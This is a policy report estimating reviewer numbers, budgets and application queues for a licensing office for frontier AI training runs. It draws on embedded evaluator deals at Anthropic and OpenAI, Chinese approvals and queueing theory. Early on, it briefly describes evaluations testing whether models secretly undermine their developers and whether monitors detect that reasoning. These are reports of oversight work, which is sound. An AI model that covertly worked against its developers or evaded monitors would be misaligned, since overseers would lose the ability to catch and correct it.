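In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. The two companies have since taken different approaches.

On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticize publicly. METR's employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. A licensing office would need to see the architecture, because reviewers must know a model's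 size and design to check how much compute a run will use.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of the company's August risk report and needs approval to publish. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, was the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named, but its work is at an early stage.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by Mowshowitz, describes the agreements OpenAI signed with four organizations on November 16. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, using samples of checkpoints, records of what the model did, and monitoring logs. This comes closest to a review of a particular training run, although it will inform decisions about later runs and cannot prevent this one. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will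 help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs. The other two organizations are Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and Transluce.

| Assessment | Subject | People | Duration | Staff-hours (calculation for this reference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against the developer, and whether safeguards would notice | 6 | 4 months | about 3,000 |
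| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | 6 | | about 750 a month |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of tests for misbehavior | | 6 weeks | |

Apollo's 3,000 hours cover one fairly narrow question. The team will examine whether training encouraged models to undermine their developers, whether hard tests can provoke such behavior, whether models have tried it during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. If each of the other four questions in a licensing review took half as much work, the whole review would take about 9,000 hours (calculated for this report; the one-half figure is invented). But this is a pilot, and some of the time will go into learning OpenAI's systems and working out methods, so a second assessment by the same team should be shorter.

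Critics think OpenAI has fallen short of Altman's promise. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal messages, the company limits which employees they can talk to, and none of the four assessments checks whether it follows its own safety commitments. Mowshowitz still welcomed the assessments as a first step. OpenAI says it developed the rules with the evaluators to balance deep access against security and confidentiality.

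Staff contact with outside evaluators has also become a source of tension. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, employees who fear for their jobs will say less to a reviewer. A licensing law could protect them and let officials demand documents, which a contract between a laboratory and its evaluator is unlikely to do.

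### China's approval system

China already approves public-facing generative AI services case by case, but it does not license training. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company needs approval for a service that could influence public opinion. The company applies to its provincial internet regulator, which reviews the application first and then passes it to the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. A company whose product only uses an already approved model can register with the province instead.

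The national regulator counted 238 approvals in 2024, about one every working day (calculation for this reference), bringing the total to 302. Provincial offices registered another 105 products that year. The national regulator's published lists include the date of each approval but not of the application, so outsiders cannot calculate the average wait. Companies have described waits of several months.

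The system can handle this volume partly because applicants do much of the testing themselves or through a hired firm. Under the technical standard published in 2024, an applicant prepares at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it is not supposed to answer. Many of the questions concern politics and other banned content, so officials can apply the same standard to hundreds of chatbots, but they could not assess frontier training runs this way.

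The division of labor would be easier to copy. A licensing office could reserve its specialists for new base models and have a second group handle small updates to models the specialists had already reviewed.

### Where the reviewers would come from

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that evaluators can easily earn more at a private company than in government. He suggested that CAISI recruit people for limited "tours of duty" (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). Even the higher pay in the 2024 model bill probably wouldn't make up for shares in companies that hope to go public at trillion-dollar valuations.

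Besides the money, anyone considering a senior post at CAISI would now have to consider the risk of losing it quickly. Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, gave up his Anthropic shares and moved across the country to lead CAISI in April 2026. The White House removed him after four days, reportedly because of his ties to Anthropic. His successor resigned within months, and in November CAISI still had no permanent head.

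Congress may give CAISI more money. A bill that the House science committee approved unanimously would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the center will eventually need closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody could yet know how much it would need. Estimating how many reviews the center would carry out and how long each would take would help settle the figure.

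The private evaluators are small too, and they compete with the laboratories for the same people. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* repeats a claim from the film *The AI Doc* that more than 20,000 people work on artificial general intelligence and fewer than 200 specifically on safety. The safety figure is probably too low, given the teams at developers, government institutes and non-profits, but only some of the people on those teams could assess a training run.

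Confidentiality rules could make the shortage worse. Anthropic and OpenAI worry that evaluators will take secrets to rivals, and one measure under discussion would stop an evaluator embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Eight developers with separate teams of six would need 48 evaluators (calculation for this reference). A public office could use one team for several developers, as drug regulators do, if the developers trusted it with their secrets.

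One way to ease the hiring problem is to let private auditors do much of the review. A draft of the Great American AI Act would have CAISI license independent organizations to audit models. Developers would have to hire one, but they would not have to follow its recommendations. Auditors could pay their staff more than the government does and pass the cost on to developers. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. With common standards, auditors would not each have to devise their own tests.

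Auditors who depend on a few large clients may be reluctant to upset them. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for Accenture's evaluation work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. A government could reduce this conflict of interest by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a common fund. It would still need its own experts to recognize a bad audit.

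Private auditors would at first hire from the same small group of specialists, so they would add capacity only as fast as they trained new people. The shortage is likely to be less severe for checks on parameter security and containment, because a licensing office could use people from the much larger cybersecurity industry. It would be worst for predicting what a new model will be able to do, because most people with experience of frontier training work for the companies that would apply.

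## How many staff would case-by-case licensing need?

An office that licensed only the main training runs of frontier models would need roughly 20 to 80 full-time reviewers. It could need hundreds if it had to review experiments in the same depth, and thousands if the compute limit were much lower. These estimates are the number of applications per year times the hours needed to review each one, divided by 1,500 working hours per person per year. Staff numbers and budgets without a named source are calculations made for this report.

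### Five volumes at four levels of effort

The table uses one round number for each of the five volumes estimated for 2027. The fourth number, 500, is above the estimated range of 150 to 400 because that range leaves out further training of finished models and experiments at smaller companies.

BIS spends about nine hours on an average export application. A 200-hour review takes slightly less work than an average amendment to a reactor license. A 2,000-hour review is toward the lower end of the planning range for a developer's first frontier application, which is 1,000 to 10,000 hours. The Kemmerer reactor permit took about 20,000 hours.

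| What needs a license | Applications a year | Staff at 9 hours each | Staff at 200 hours | Staff at 2,000 hours | Staff at 20,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released models with at least a tenth of the largest run's compute | 15 | 0.1 | 2 | **20** | 200 |
| Released models above 10^26 FLOP | 40 | 0.2 | 5 | **53** | 533 |
| Released models above 10^25 FLOP | 60 | 0.4 | 8 | **80** | 800 |
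| All runs above 10^25 FLOP, including experiments | 500 | 3 | **67** | 667 | 6,667 |
| All runs above 10^24 FLOP, including experiments | 5,000 | **30** | **667** | 6,667 | 66,667 |

The numbers in bold are the most plausible. For released frontier models, 2,000 hours is a reasonable average, since Apollo Research's assessment at OpenAI takes about 3,000 hours for a single question. Two hundred hours is five weeks of work for one person, which might be enough for a small update to a model the office already knows. At 20,000 hours, a review would occupy 13 people for a year. An office might do that for one unusually worrying run, but nothing in the evidence suggests it would be normal.

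Most of the runs in the last two rows are experiments, and many repeat earlier ones with small changes. The office would probably need more than 67 people for 500 runs, because some of those runs are main runs. If 60 of them took 2,000 hours each to review and the other 440 took 200, it would need 139 people. For 5,000 runs, nine hours each would leave reviewers time for little more than checking that the forms were complete.

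The 1,500 working hours are the least uncertain input. The NRC's figure fell from 1,507 to 1,481 in a year, partly because the pandemic years, when staff took less leave, dropped out of its rolling average. Using 1,481 would raise the estimate in the second row from 53 people to 54.

### One scenario, role by role

Suppose the office receives 40 applications a year for runs above 10^26 FLOP and spends an average of 2,000 hours on each, which requires 53 reviewers. That average could come from eight first-time applicants at 4,000 hours per review and 32 later applications at 1,500 hours. If no new developers applied in the second year, all 40 reviews would take 1,500 hours each and the office would need 40 reviewers.

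The saving on later applications is hard to predict. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety review of the first Hermes test reactor came in 6 percent under its estimate, according to the agency's *Licensing Efficiencies*, but the agency overestimated the review of the similar Hermes 2 by much more. A new AI office could make the same mistake and hire too many people for its second year.

No agency publishes a breakdown by role that would fit a training license, so the hours in the next table are judgments.

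| Role | Main task | Hours per application | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning reviewers | Predict capabilities; check the training plan, data and tests | 900 | 24 |
| Security specialists | Test protection against theft and the model's containment | 400 | 11 |
| Partner agencies | Assess military, nuclear, biological and chemical risks | 300 | 8 |
| Lawyers | Draft conditions and defend decisions | 150 | 4 |
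| Case managers | Keep the file, schedule and questions in order | 150 | 4 |
| Appeals staff | Handle disputes and hearings | 100 | 3 |
| All review work | | 2,000 | 53 |
| Inspectors | Check that approved runs keep to their terms | 450 per approved run | 10 |
| Total | | | 64 |

The staff numbers do not add up exactly because of rounding.

Nine hundred hours would give three machine-learning reviewers seven and a half weeks each on an application. They get the largest share of the hours because the hardest thing to judge is what the finished model will be able to do. Two security specialists would have five weeks each, enough time to visit the data center and try to break out of the training environment.

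Three partner departments would have 100 hours each. These eight people would not appear in the licensing office's own budget.

The legal work depends on how much officials negotiate. Cerebras and Nvidia's export permissions for shipments to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia required matching investment in the United States. According to Tom's Hardware's *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth of its licensing*, officials therefore have to negotiate each of these cases without a standard template. If a training license came with similar individual terms, 150 hours of legal work would probably be too few.

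The appeals estimate assumes an 85 percent approval rate, the figure Tom's Hardware gives for BIS in fiscal 2023. At that rate, six of the 40 applications would be denied or returned without a decision. The table includes 4,000 hours for all appeals, enough for two or three hearings of the length Hiser estimated for the first Hermes reactor.

#### Inspectors

A license limits what a developer may do, so somebody has to check that the run matches the application. The estimate of 450 hours is based on two inspectors each spending two days a week on an approved run for 14 weeks. They would compare the chips in use with the approved compute, watch tests of intermediate checkpoints, and look for changes to the data or methods. With 34 approved runs a year, this takes about ten people.

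The office could use fewer inspectors by visiting low-risk runs less often. The NRC sets the interval between routine inspections of hospitals and other users of radioactive materials according to risk. It expects to spend $10.6 million on inspecting about 2,200 of these license holders in fiscal 2026, which pays for roughly 14 hours per license holder at its standard hourly rate.

These ten inspectors would not search for unlicensed runs. According to the GAO, BIS had 247 enforcement positions and 218 licensing positions in fiscal 2024. The gap is likely to grow. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, asked Congress to increase the enforcement unit from 299 positions to 669, saying its officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. He was arguing for his own bureau's budget, but a licensing regime with credible penalties would also need investigators. The number needed would depend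 on how easily developers could hide a run.

### What it would cost

The cost per person varies by more than a factor of two, depending on what it includes.

| Basis for the cost | Yearly cost per person | Cost of 64 people |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries and benefits of NRC staff who work directly on its mission | $228,000 | $15 million |
| New engineers and technical experts at BIS | $308,000 | $20 million |
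| Average across the whole BIS budget request for fiscal 2027 | $418,000 | $27 million |
| Full cost at the NRC, with managers, computers, offices and other support | $499,000 | $32 million |

The second figure is the $11.7 million that Kessler requested for Export Administration, the licensing side of BIS, divided by the 38 positions it would fund. The third is calculated from the $450 million and 1,077 positions in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. The other two come from the NRC's fee calculation for 2026.

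The NRC's full cost is the best basis for estimating the cost of a new office, which has to pay for its own managers, secure computers and personnel department. An established bureau can put extra engineers under existing managers. Salaries and benefits for the staff who do the NRC's direct work make up less than half of its full hourly rate.

AI specialists would cost more than the NRC's staff. If the 35 machine-learning and security reviewers received 50% more in pay and benefits, the budget would rise by about $4 million. The office would also need chips for its own tests, and renting 200 H100s for a year at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour each costs $2.6 to $5.3 million. The total would be about $40 million a year.

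$40 million is four times CAISI's yearly budget, but less than half of the $100 million that Jay Obernolte, the sponsor of the House bill to fund CAISI, expects it to need eventually. Spread over 40 applications, $40 million is $1 million each, or 0.5 to 1 percent of the cost of the chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP.

The office would also have to allow for vacancies. At the end of fiscal 2024, 52 of BIS's 585 positions were vacant, according to the GAO. At the same vacancy rate, the office would need about 70 positions to keep 64 filled.

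A licensing office would have little protection against sudden staff losses. The NRC expected to lose about 121 of its 1,703 mission staff in fiscal 2026, mainly because of a government resignation program. The Commerce Department lost roughly 20 percent of its staff, according to Warren's letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee. If a licensing office with 53 reviewers lost a fifth of them, it could finish only 32 of its 40 yearly reviews at the same depth.

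### What changes the result most

The next table starts from the scenario with 40 applications and 53 review staff, and changes one input at a time. It leaves out inspectors.

| Input | Starting value | Changed to | Review staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of review | 2,000 hours | 500 to 10,000 hours | 13 to 267 |
| Unit of licensing | One license per model | One license a year for each of eight developers | 11 |
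| Threshold, for released models only | 10^26 FLOP | A tenth of the largest run's compute (15 models) | 20 |
| Threshold, for released models only | 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (60 models) | 80 |
| Experiments above 10^26 FLOP | Exempt | 8 to 32 more applications | 64 to 96 |
| Working hours per person | 1,500 | 1,200 to 1,800 | 67 to 44 |

Staffing needs depend most on the depth of review, which could plausibly vary by a factor of 20. Recording the hours spent on the first ten applications would therefore improve the staffing plan more than a better forecast of the number of models.

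If only released models need a license, the threshold has relatively little effect on staffing. Lowering it a hundredfold, from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP, would bring in perhaps 26 to 42 more models a year. For the smallest models, this estimate uses the pace of releases up to mid-2025. If each review took 2,000 hours, the office would need about 90 to 110 reviewers, roughly twice as many as at the 10^26 threshold.

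Including experiments adds at most 43 staff at a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. If each review still takes 2,000 hours, the total rises from 80 to 667 at 10^25 FLOP and reaches 6,667 at 10^24. A legislature that wants a low threshold therefore has to decide first how to treat experiments.

The unit of licensing has a large effect in the table only because the hours per license stay the same. A review of a developer's whole program would probably take longer because it would cover more. With eight developers and 40 models, the saving in staff time disappears if each program review takes 10,000 hours.

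### Short checks for most runs, full review for a few

In a two-tier system, every application gets a short check, and officials send the ones that raise new questions to full review. The number of staff is then:

staff needed = applications × (hours per check + share sent to full review × hours per full review) ÷ 1,500

If a check takes 20 hours and a full review takes 2,000, the two tiers take equal staff time when officials send 1 percent of applications to full review. Above that share, full reviews take most of the time.

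| Share sent to full review | Staff for 500 applications | Staff for 5,000 applications |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13 | 133 |
| 5% | 40 | 400 |
| 10% | 73 | 733 |
| 20% | 140 | 1,400 |

At a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the office would need 87 people if it gave the 60 main runs full review and the 440 other runs only the short check. Seven of those people would be needed for the short checks. If every run got full review, the office would need 667 people.

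The design works only if officials can recognize the difficult cases in 20 hours. Some triggers for full review are easy to check:

- a new base model above a stated size;
- the developer's first application;
- further training that exceeds a third of the compute already licensed;
- a recent security failure or a breach of an earlier license.

A new training method is harder to recognize, because a developer can describe it as a small change to an old one. *Certified Safe* suggests adjusting the requirements to a company's record and to how innovative its model is. A good record is some evidence of a developer's honesty and care, but weaker evidence of what its next model will do.

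Random audits would help catch mistakes and misleading applications. BIS carried out 1,509 checks on foreign buyers in 2023, according to the GAO, or one for every 25 applications it processed. If the AI office picked the same share of the 440 short-check cases for full review, it would need another 23 people. That would bring the total to 110, still a sixth of the staff needed to review every application in full.

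The short checks would also suit a flat fee. The NRC charges flat fees for many routine applications, based on a five-year average of the hours they take, and reviews the actual hours every two years. An AI office that did this would find out fairly soon if its 20-hour checks had started taking 40 hours.

### One license for a whole research program

The office could instead license a developer's research program for a year. The developer would describe the kinds of experiment it planned, their maximum size, the methods and data it would use, and the conditions under which it would stop. Once officials had approved the program, the developer would only have to notify the office before each run. Any run outside the approved limits would need its own license.

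Suppose 15 developers carry out 5,000 runs above 10^24 FLOP in a year. The office spends 5,000 hours on each developer's program and five hours on each run's notice. It still spends 2,000 hours reviewing each of the 40 main runs above 10^26 FLOP. The total is 180,000 hours, which would take 120 staff.

That is exactly as many as the office would need under a two-tier system that gave each run a 20-hour check and the main runs a full review as well. With these assumptions, a program license saves no staff, but it lets developers start routine experiments without waiting and lets officials see how the experiments fit together. Someone reviewing a single small run might not notice that it was one of 50 steps toward a much more capable model.

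The weakness of program licenses is that officials approve experiments before anyone has designed them. A research program can change direction within weeks after a surprising result. If the approved limits are narrow, the developer will keep applying for changes, and if they are wide, the license will cover runs that officials never considered. For this reason, it makes sense to leave the largest runs out of program licenses.

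Under MIRI's draft treaty, a similar license could cover one model and the experiments that prepare for it. The 2,500 applications estimated for that draft came from about 435 models. At 200 hours per license, the office would need 58 reviewers instead of 333. The hours per license would probably rise, so the actual reduction in staff would be smaller.

However, combining the licenses would not reduce inspectors' work if they had to attend every run. If one American and one Chinese inspector each spent a working week on every run, 2,500 runs would require 133 inspectors. If inspectors spent a total of only 14 hours on each run, which is how long the NRC spends per year on a user of radioactive materials, about 23 would be enough.

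### Comparison with existing agencies

The office in the role-by-role scenario would be small for a federal regulator:

| Agency or unit | Staff |
|---|---|
| Office for 40 frontier applications, with inspectors | 64 |
| EU AI Office, 2025 | more than 125 |
| BIS licensing side, fiscal 2024 | 218 positions |
| BIS enforcement, requested for fiscal 2027 | 669 positions |
| Office for 500 applications, all with full review, without inspectors | 667 |
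| FAA Aircraft Certification Service | more than 1,400 |
| NRC staff working directly on its mission, fiscal 2026 | 1,582 |
| Office for 5,000 applications, all with full review, without inspectors | 6,667 |

The FAA's certification service, which approves new types of aircraft, employs engineers, scientists, inspectors and test pilots, according to *Certified Safe*. An AI office of 667 people would be about half the size of that service. Congress could afford that, but the office would need about 300 machine-learning reviewers if the split between roles stayed the same.

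Finding them would be much harder than finding 24. *Certified Safe* reports that about 5 percent of people with doctorates in AI worked in government, compared with about 9 percent of all doctorate holders and 15 percent of Americans. These figures predate the recent rise in salaries at AI companies, so the current share could be lower.

The proposal includes several ways to reduce the number of specialists needed. Trusted developers could run automated tests themselves, academics could join individual reviews as consultants, and only the senior officials who decide on approvals would need rare expertise. Letting developers run the tests saves the most time but makes the office depend on results from the companies it regulates. Academics would be useful for technical questions, although many have never worked on a frontier training run.

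The NRC's work on radioactive materials is the better comparison for an office that handles thousands of simple cases. The NRC budgets $45.3 million for about 2,200 license holders. At its full cost per person, that would pay for about 90 staff, or one for every 24 license holders. Most license holders do things the agency has seen many times, such as X-raying welds or treating patients. An AI office could reach a similar ratio for experiments only with written standards that its junior staff could apply.

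### Is the frontier small enough?

*Certified Safe* argues that individual approval is manageable because frontier training is so expensive that few companies can pay for it. The regulator would therefore have only a few projects to review at any time and could give each one more attention. *Certified Safe* calls the number of companies a "shallow" challenge. It also predicts that the regulator would improve with practice, since the regulator would see confidential results from every developer while each developer would see only its own.

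The staffing figures support this for the main runs of frontier models. Even at 10,000 hours each, the top of the planning range, 15 applications would take 100 people. *Frontier AI Regulation* would limit licenses to the highest-risk activities to keep the number of applications low. A government could also introduce licensing in steps. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that developers first give notice of frontier runs, later submit a risk assessment for each, and perhaps eventually need approval for particular runs. The agency would then know how many runs to expect, and roughly how long an assessment takes, before it had to hire for licensing.

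The argument against case-by-case licensing also starts from the need for expert attention. If a dangerous model can come from a run well below the frontier, or if a small experiment can show how to build one, then licensing only the largest runs misses much of the risk. Covering the rest of that risk would mean licensing hundreds or thousands of runs, and no government could hire enough specialists to study them all.

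*Certified Safe* takes part of this objection seriously, calling the aging of a compute threshold a "deep" challenge. Training a model with the capabilities expected at the 10^26 threshold cost over $150 million in 2024. The paper cites Paul Scharre's projection that this would fall to $1 million by 2028 and to less than $100,000 before 2030. A regulator that tried to cover every such model would eventually have to regulate anyone who owned a few chips.

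But the projection combines cheaper chips with better algorithms, and only cheaper chips lower the cost of a 10^26 FLOP run. By the proposal's own figure, the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years. At that rate, a $150 million run would still cost about $38 million in 2028. The number of companies above a fixed threshold should therefore grow much more slowly than the projection suggests. It would grow as fast as projected only if the legislature kept lowering the threshold to cover models with the same capabilities.

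The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether runs below the frontier need an expert's individual judgment. At a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, reviewing the 440 runs that do not lead directly to a released model would take about 6 people at 20 hours per run, 59 at 200 hours, or 587 at 2,000 hours. Individual licensing is feasible at 20 hours per run, even if every experiment needs a license, but not at 2,000.

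For established developers, the first two figures seem more realistic, because many experiments are small variations on known methods and officials would already have reviewed the developer's security. Short checks are harder to defend under a moratorium with very low limits, because the limits are set that low in case small runs become dangerous as algorithms improve. MIRI's draft partly avoids this problem by allowing only techniques on an approved list. Reviewers would then mostly check whether a run used an approved technique, which takes less time than predicting what a new one might produce. The people who decide what goes on the list would have to make the difficult judgments instead.

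## How long would applicants wait, and what would the wait cost?

An office with exactly enough reviewers for an average year will still build up a queue. Applications arrive unevenly, and reviewers can't save the hours of a quiet month for a busy one. Suppose an office can decide four applications a month and receives none in January and eight in February. The average is still four a month, but four of February's applicants have to wait until March.

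The estimate of 53 reviewers for 40 frontier applications assumes that every reviewer has work to do all year, but an office needs some spare time to keep waits short. Waiting times and costs in this section without a named source are this report's own calculations.

### How many applications are pending at once

Little's law connects the length of the wait to the size of the backlog:

applications pending = applications per day × days each one takes

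*Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little 2011) gives a short proof of the law. The proof starts with the total number of days that applications spend pending in some period. Dividing that total by the length of the period gives the average number pending, and dividing it by the number of applications gives the average wait. The law follows because both averages come from the same total. It holds no matter how unevenly applications arrive or in what order the office takes them. But it describes only a past period, so it can't predict how long the next applicant will wait.

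The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* gives about 30,500 applications for 2025 and an average decision time of 62 days. That is about 84 a day, so on average about 5,200 were pending. The true number was probably higher, since the 62-day average excludes undecided applications.

The law also provides a check on official averages. If BIS had 10,000 applications pending and still handled 84 a day, the average wait would be about 120 days, even if the bureau published a different figure. An office that received 32 training applications a year and took 62 days to process each one would have only five or six pending at a time.

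### A queue for training licenses

To predict the wait, an office needs a model of how applications arrive and how long reviews take. The mathematician Agner Krarup Erlang developed one for telephone exchanges in the early 20th century, and TU Berlin's *M/M/c, M/M/1/K, and Erlang Models* gives the formula. Here, review teams take the place of telephone lines.

Suppose applications arrive at random and the office has four teams, each reviewing one application at a time. A review takes 30 days on average, but one in twenty takes more than 90. The four teams together can finish about 49 reviews a year, or about 12 each. At 2,000 staff-hours per review, each team would need about 16 people.

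The calculation starts with A, the average number of teams at work:

A = applications per year × 30 ÷ 365

The chance that a new applicant finds all four teams busy is:

chance of waiting = X ÷ (1 + A + A² ÷ 2 + A³ ÷ 6 + X), where X = (A⁴ ÷ 24) ÷ (1 − A ÷ 4)

The average time from application to decision is then:

days to a decision = 30 + chance of waiting × 30 ÷ (4 − A)

The 30 days are the review itself, and the rest is the wait for a free team. The wait grows very quickly as 4 − A, the average number of idle teams, approaches zero.

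| | 39 applications a year | 46 applications a year |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of teams at work (A) | 3.205 | 3.781 |
| X | 22.1 | 155.4 |
| Chance of waiting for a team | 60% | 88% |
| Average wait for a team | 23 days | 121 days |
| Average time to a decision | 53 days | 151 days |
| Average number pending, by Little's law | 6 | 19 |

An 18 percent increase in applications would nearly triple the average time to a decision, even though the office could still decide more applications than it receives. At 46 applications, one in five applicants would wait more than 200 days for their review to start if the office took applications in the order they arrived. Adding a fifth team would cut the average from 151 days to 42.

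The 151 days are a long-run average, and an office that opened without a backlog would take several years to reach it. Waits would also be shorter if reviews varied less in length. If every review took exactly 30 days, the wait for a team would fall by roughly half.

An office with less spare capacity also takes longer to recover from an interruption. If a shutdown as long as the 43-day one of late 2025 stopped the four teams while developers kept filing, about five applications would pile up, whether the office receives 39 or 46 a year. At 39 a year, the teams could review nearly ten more annually and would clear the backlog in about six months. At 46, they could review fewer than three more annually and would need two years.

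### Bunched applications

The formula assumes that developers apply independently of each other, but they may not, because they buy the same new chips at about the same time and react to each other's models. In Epoch AI's table of models, Anthropic, xAI, Moonshot, Alibaba, OpenAI and DeepSeek all released models within the same nine days in April 2026. Release dates are weak evidence of when runs start, since companies also time releases for publicity and some of these models were probably updates. But they suggest that applications would cluster and that waits would be longer than the formula predicts.

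If the 39 applications came in groups of three at random intervals, the average time to a decision would rise from 53 days to about 85. With 46 applications, it would rise from 151 days to about 283. The total work would be the same, but the office's teams would more often be idle and then face several applications at once.

Applications would bunch up most when the license requirement took effect. The earlier estimate was 25 applications in the first month, nine of them for runs already in progress. If all 25 arrived on the first day and each review took exactly 30 days, four teams would need seven months to finish, and the average applicant would wait 109 days for a decision.

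If the office reviewed the nine interrupted runs first in such a surge, their developers would wait 50 days on average and 90 at most. Developers whose runs had not started would wait longer, but many of them would not need a decision yet. The average over all 25 would stay at 109 days, so reporting only that figure would not show the benefit of this order.

### Waits compared with the pace of development

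Frontier training runs have lasted about three months. Epoch AI lists 95 days for GPT-4, 100 for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 89 for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and 90 for Grok 3. A 53-day wait is therefore more than half the length of each of these runs, and a 151-day wait is longer than any of them.

The same wait would matter less if training runs were longer. Epoch AI found that training time for frontier language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, although the four runs above, published between 2023 and early 2025, show no increase. Epoch AI expects runs longer than about nine months to be uneconomic, because a developer that started later could use better chips and algorithms.

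By the same reasoning, a delayed developer can make up some of the lost time. Epoch's central estimate is that algorithms improve threefold a year. After a 60-day wait, a developer would need about 17 percent less compute for the same result, so a 100-day run would take 83 days and the net delay would be 43 days. This works only if the license lets the developer adopt the better methods. If each change of method needs a new review, the developer has to choose between training with old methods and waiting again.

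Competition makes waiting more harmful to developers. Between February 2024, when GPT-4 lost first place on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, and June 2026, 17 models led the index, for a median of about seven weeks each. A developer could therefore expect the leading model to change about once during a 53-day wait and about three times during a 151-day wait.

This probably exaggerates the commercial damage. Epoch counts a model as the new leader whenever its score is higher, even when the difference is within the margin of error, and The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* notes that the steps between leaders have become smaller. Competitors would keep their places if they all needed licenses and waited equally long, but their waits would differ. With 39 applications a year, 40 percent of applicants would get a team immediately, while one in eight would wait more than 60 days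 for one. Developers in countries without a licensing rule would not wait at all.

### The cost of an idle cluster

Waiting is most expensive when the chips are already installed and sit idle. A 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 29,000 H100s. Leaving them idle for 60 days wastes 42 million chip-hours. At the rental prices Denain and Wu use, $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, that costs $63 to $125 million, or 60 percent of what the chips cost for the run itself.

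Waiting would cost much more for the largest clusters. In May 2025, Epoch AI put those under construction at around $10 billion each. At $36,000 per H100, that buys about 280,000 chips, which would rent for $0.6 to $1.2 billion over 60 days. At the depreciation rate Epoch uses, 36 percent a year, a $10 billion cluster loses about $0.6 billion of its value in 60 days. The lower end of the range is probably closer to the owner's real loss, because rental prices include electricity that idle chips mostly don't use.

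A fifth review team of 16 people would cost about $8 million a year at the NRC's full cost per person, much less than leaving one cluster of 29,000 chips idle for 60 days. If the office saved money by running close to full capacity, the resulting delays could easily cost developers many times what it saved.

#### Applying early

These figures probably overstate the cost of waiting, because developers could apply before their chips were ready, either during the long period of experiments that Epoch AI describes or while building the cluster. A developer that applied six months ahead could wait 151 days without losing any training time. If the chips were ready before the application was approved, the developer could use them to run smaller experiments, generate training data or serve users.

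Chips would then sit idle mainly because of late changes to the training plan. Suppose the last experiments show that a different mix of data works better, and the office needs 30 days to review the change. If 29,000 chips had no other use in the meantime, the delay would cost $31 to $63 million. The office could avoid much of this delay by listing in the license which changes a developer may make without asking, and by sending other changes back to the team that reviewed the original plan. If every change went to the back of the queue, developers would have a strong reason to stick with a plan they knew was worse, or to change it without telling the office.

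Early applications also create work. A plan filed six months ahead is less precise, so officials may have to review parts of it twice. Developers unsure of their plans might file several versions and drop the ones they didn't need. Seven such filings a year would raise the office's load from 39 applications to 46 and push the average time to a decision toward 151 days, which would give developers more reason to file early. Fees would do little to discourage this, because even $670,000 for a 2,000-hour review is small next to the cost of a frontier run. Limiting how many applications each developer can have pending would work better.

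### Delay as a benefit

People who want a moratorium would not consider all of this delay harmful. If the law is meant to slow frontier training until someone can show that it is safe, idle chips are a sign that the law is working. They could add that developers have recently chosen similar delays. Anthropic postponed pretraining by six weeks, which is not much shorter than the 53-day average in the example.

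A queue is a poor way to slow development. Its length depends on how many reviewers the office has and who applies that month, so it can delay a harmless medical model longer than a dangerous general one. Waiting 121 days for a review team does not make a training run safer, because nobody is examining the application during that time. A long queue also pressures officials to shorten their reviews. A legislature that wants slower progress could instead set a fixed waiting period for the largest runs. Developers could plan around that, and it would not depend on keeping the office understaffed.

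### What happens when a deadline passes

A law can limit how long the office may take, but it then has to specify what happens when the office is late. If the limit were 90 days, as it is for US export licenses, about 7 applications would be late in the example with 39 a year, and about 27 in the example with 46. These figures assume that late applications stay in the queue until a team finishes reviewing them.

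Automatic approval gives applicants the most certainty. The FDA uses a version of it for drug trials. A company may begin testing a new drug in people 30 days after the agency receives its application, unless the agency orders a hold. Similarly, BIS treats a department that does not respond as having no objection.

Automatic approval would suit frontier training badly because it would favor the applications most in need of review. A difficult application takes longer to review, so it is more likely to pass the deadline and be licensed without anyone deciding to approve it. Developers would also gain by filing huge applications, and by answering questions slowly unless the clock stopped while they did so. Without settled tests, an AI office would also find it harder than the FDA does to decide on a hold within 30 days.

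Automatic refusal is safer for the public but lets an office refuse applications by doing nothing. BIS has a limited form of it, in which an intended denial becomes final on the 45th day unless the bureau decides otherwise, but by then officials have studied the application and given reasons. A developer refused only because the teams were busy would not learn what was wrong with its plan and would probably apply again. If all seven late applicants in the first example reapplied, the office would receive 46 applications instead of 39.

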